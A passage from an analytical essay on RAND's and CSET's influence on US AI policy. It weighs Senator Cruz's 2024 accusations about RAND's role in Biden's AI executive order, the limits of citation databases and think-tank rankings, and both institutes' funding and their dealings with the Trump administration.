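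This complaint was strong because it was narrow. It did not depend on anyone's motives, and academics had made the same criticism of the field's research. An open competition would have answered most of the complaint. RAND's funding list for fiscal 2025 includes only one part of the Commerce Department, the agency for weather and oceans, so NIST, which belongs to the same department, was not paying RAND for any active work worth $100,000 or more that year.

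Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went much further in his letter to Matheny of 13 September 2024. He accused RAND of playing an outsized role in an order that he thought would discourage innovation, protect established AI companies and restrict speech. He asked RAND to explain its part in the drafting and name everyone who had worked on it. He also asked which RAND staff had been paid by another organisation, and which government grants and contracts on disinformation or AI RAND had received.

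Cruz's evidence for a link to the industry was partly sound. As he wrote, Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $16 million in 2023. Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, which places AI fellows in agencies and think tanks, including RAND, with Open Philanthropy's support. But Cruz wrongly described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Matheny had left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although its money came from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and no AI company controlled it.

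Reporting rules can protect large companies, because they cost a small firm proportionately more and a large firm can afford the lawyers. However, the order's main reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which in 2023 only the richest companies could hope to build. It would therefore have hurt small rivals mainly if later governments had lowered the threshold or cheaper computing had brought more firms above it.

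The censorship charge is weaker. Cruz cites contracts from 2021 and 2022 under which the Department of Homeland Security paid RAND to study false information, and a RAND paper that discussed requiring AI companies to moderate content. This evidence shows that RAND researched the subject and offered options Cruz disliked, but not that it removed anybody's posts or asked a company to do so.

### Six recommendations out of six

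Cruz's most interesting argument is that Biden's executive order on AI contained all six policy recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's technology and security centre, had made to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott made them on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order.

A match like this has at least three possible explanations. RAND may have persuaded the White House. The testimony and the order may have shared a source, for instance if RAND researchers had been answering the drafters' questions that summer and Alstott drew on the same work. Or the ideas may already have been circulating. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers, including biological ones, before release, so the government already favoured such tests when a witness recommended them in September.

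The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the match was without RAND. Let *q* be the chance that the order would have included any one of the recommendations anyway, and suppose for simplicity that the six were independent and that RAND's influence would have guaranteed them all. The match then multiplies the odds that RAND was influential by:

1 / *q*⁶

If the recommendations were unusual and *q* was 0.5, the match multiplies the odds by 64, which should move someone from 50% to about 98%. If they were commonplace and *q* was 0.9, it multiplies the odds by 1.9, which should move the same person to only about 65%. Both values of *q* are invented. The evidence is weaker still because the recommendations were not really independent, since a government that wants one safety measure will probably want others.

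Better evidence would be a distinctive phrase or number that appeared first in a RAND document and then in the order. Scoring other witnesses from the same months would also help. If most of them also got five or six out of six, Alstott's score would mean little, since a very long order can include almost everyone's ideas. The requests RAND didn't get would be as informative as the ones it did. RAND has confirmed that it advised the drafters, which makes its influence likely regardless of the match.

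### Citations, rankings and claims of credit

Citation databases such as Overton collect policy documents from governments, legislatures and think tanks and search them for references to research. Researchers can use them to check whether a committee report cited a paper, or to compare thousands of documents, as in the study of what Democrats and Republicans cite. But the databases miss most of the routes described above. Executive orders rarely cite think-tank reports, so even if RAND wrote large parts of section 4, the order would add nothing to its count. An institute that publishes many reports that other think tanks cite could score higher than one that wrote a single decisive paragraph of policy.

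Rankings measure reputation. The best known, the University of Pennsylvania's *Global Go To Think Tank Index*, which last appeared in 2021, asked large numbers of academics, journalists, donors and officials to nominate and rank institutes. Few people can have read much from more than a handful of the institutes listed, so old and famous ones have a great advantage. A good rank may help an institute, because officials judge reports partly by their source, but it is not evidence that the institute's advice was followed or correct.

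Institutes also report on their own influence, and they have reason to overstate it to funders and understate it to congressional critics. CSET's research leads help to write proposals and reports to funders, who want to know what their money achieved. If Cruz's account of Matheny's earlier remark is accurate, RAND described its part in the order more modestly after the controversy began. A careful reader would discount claims of influence in a funding proposal and denials of it in a reply to a hostile senator.

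### Relations with the Trump administration

RAND still does a great deal of work for the government. ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* lists a $452.5 million Pentagon task order for RAND that includes research, modelling and wargames. RAND's *About NSRD* describes the defence research agenda as aligned with the Pentagon's changing priorities, including homeland defence and preparing for war between great powers.

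RAND takes a similar position on AI. Its spokesperson told Fox that much of its analysis covers key parts of Trump's AI plan, such as secure data centres, energy and biosecurity, and that Matheny accepts that this administration may see AI policy differently from the last one. This is probably partly ordinary service to an elected government and partly caution about a client that can cancel contracts. RAND says openly that clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics. It also says that it does not advocate specific policies, which is hard to reconcile with a witness who makes six recommendations, unless "advocate" means campaigning for them afterwards.

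RAND paid a lobbying firm, Mercury Public Affairs, in connection with the research centre it runs for the Department of Homeland Security. Legis1 reports that the engagement has ended and that disclosures show no replacement. Lobbying to keep a research contract is different from lobbying for an AI law, but it shows how much RAND depends on federal money, which Legis1 puts at $328 million of its $514 million revenue in fiscal 2024.

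CSET has less federal money to lose, so it can be blunter. In August 2026 one of its researchers, Sam Bresnick, published an article in *Barron's* headlined "How America's Dizzying AI Strategy Plays Into China's Hands". CSET is instead exposed to donors, because it relies on money from outside the university. Its large 2021 grant was meant to last through 2025. In September 2026 it was still recruiting, and it expected its new research lead to meet prospective funders.

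Both institutes now deal with a government that has more AI expertise of its own, but that expertise is under closer political control. The testing centre that began as NIST's AI safety institute has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. If this leads other officials to doubt the centre's findings, they will rely more on outside institutes and have more reason to ask who funds them.
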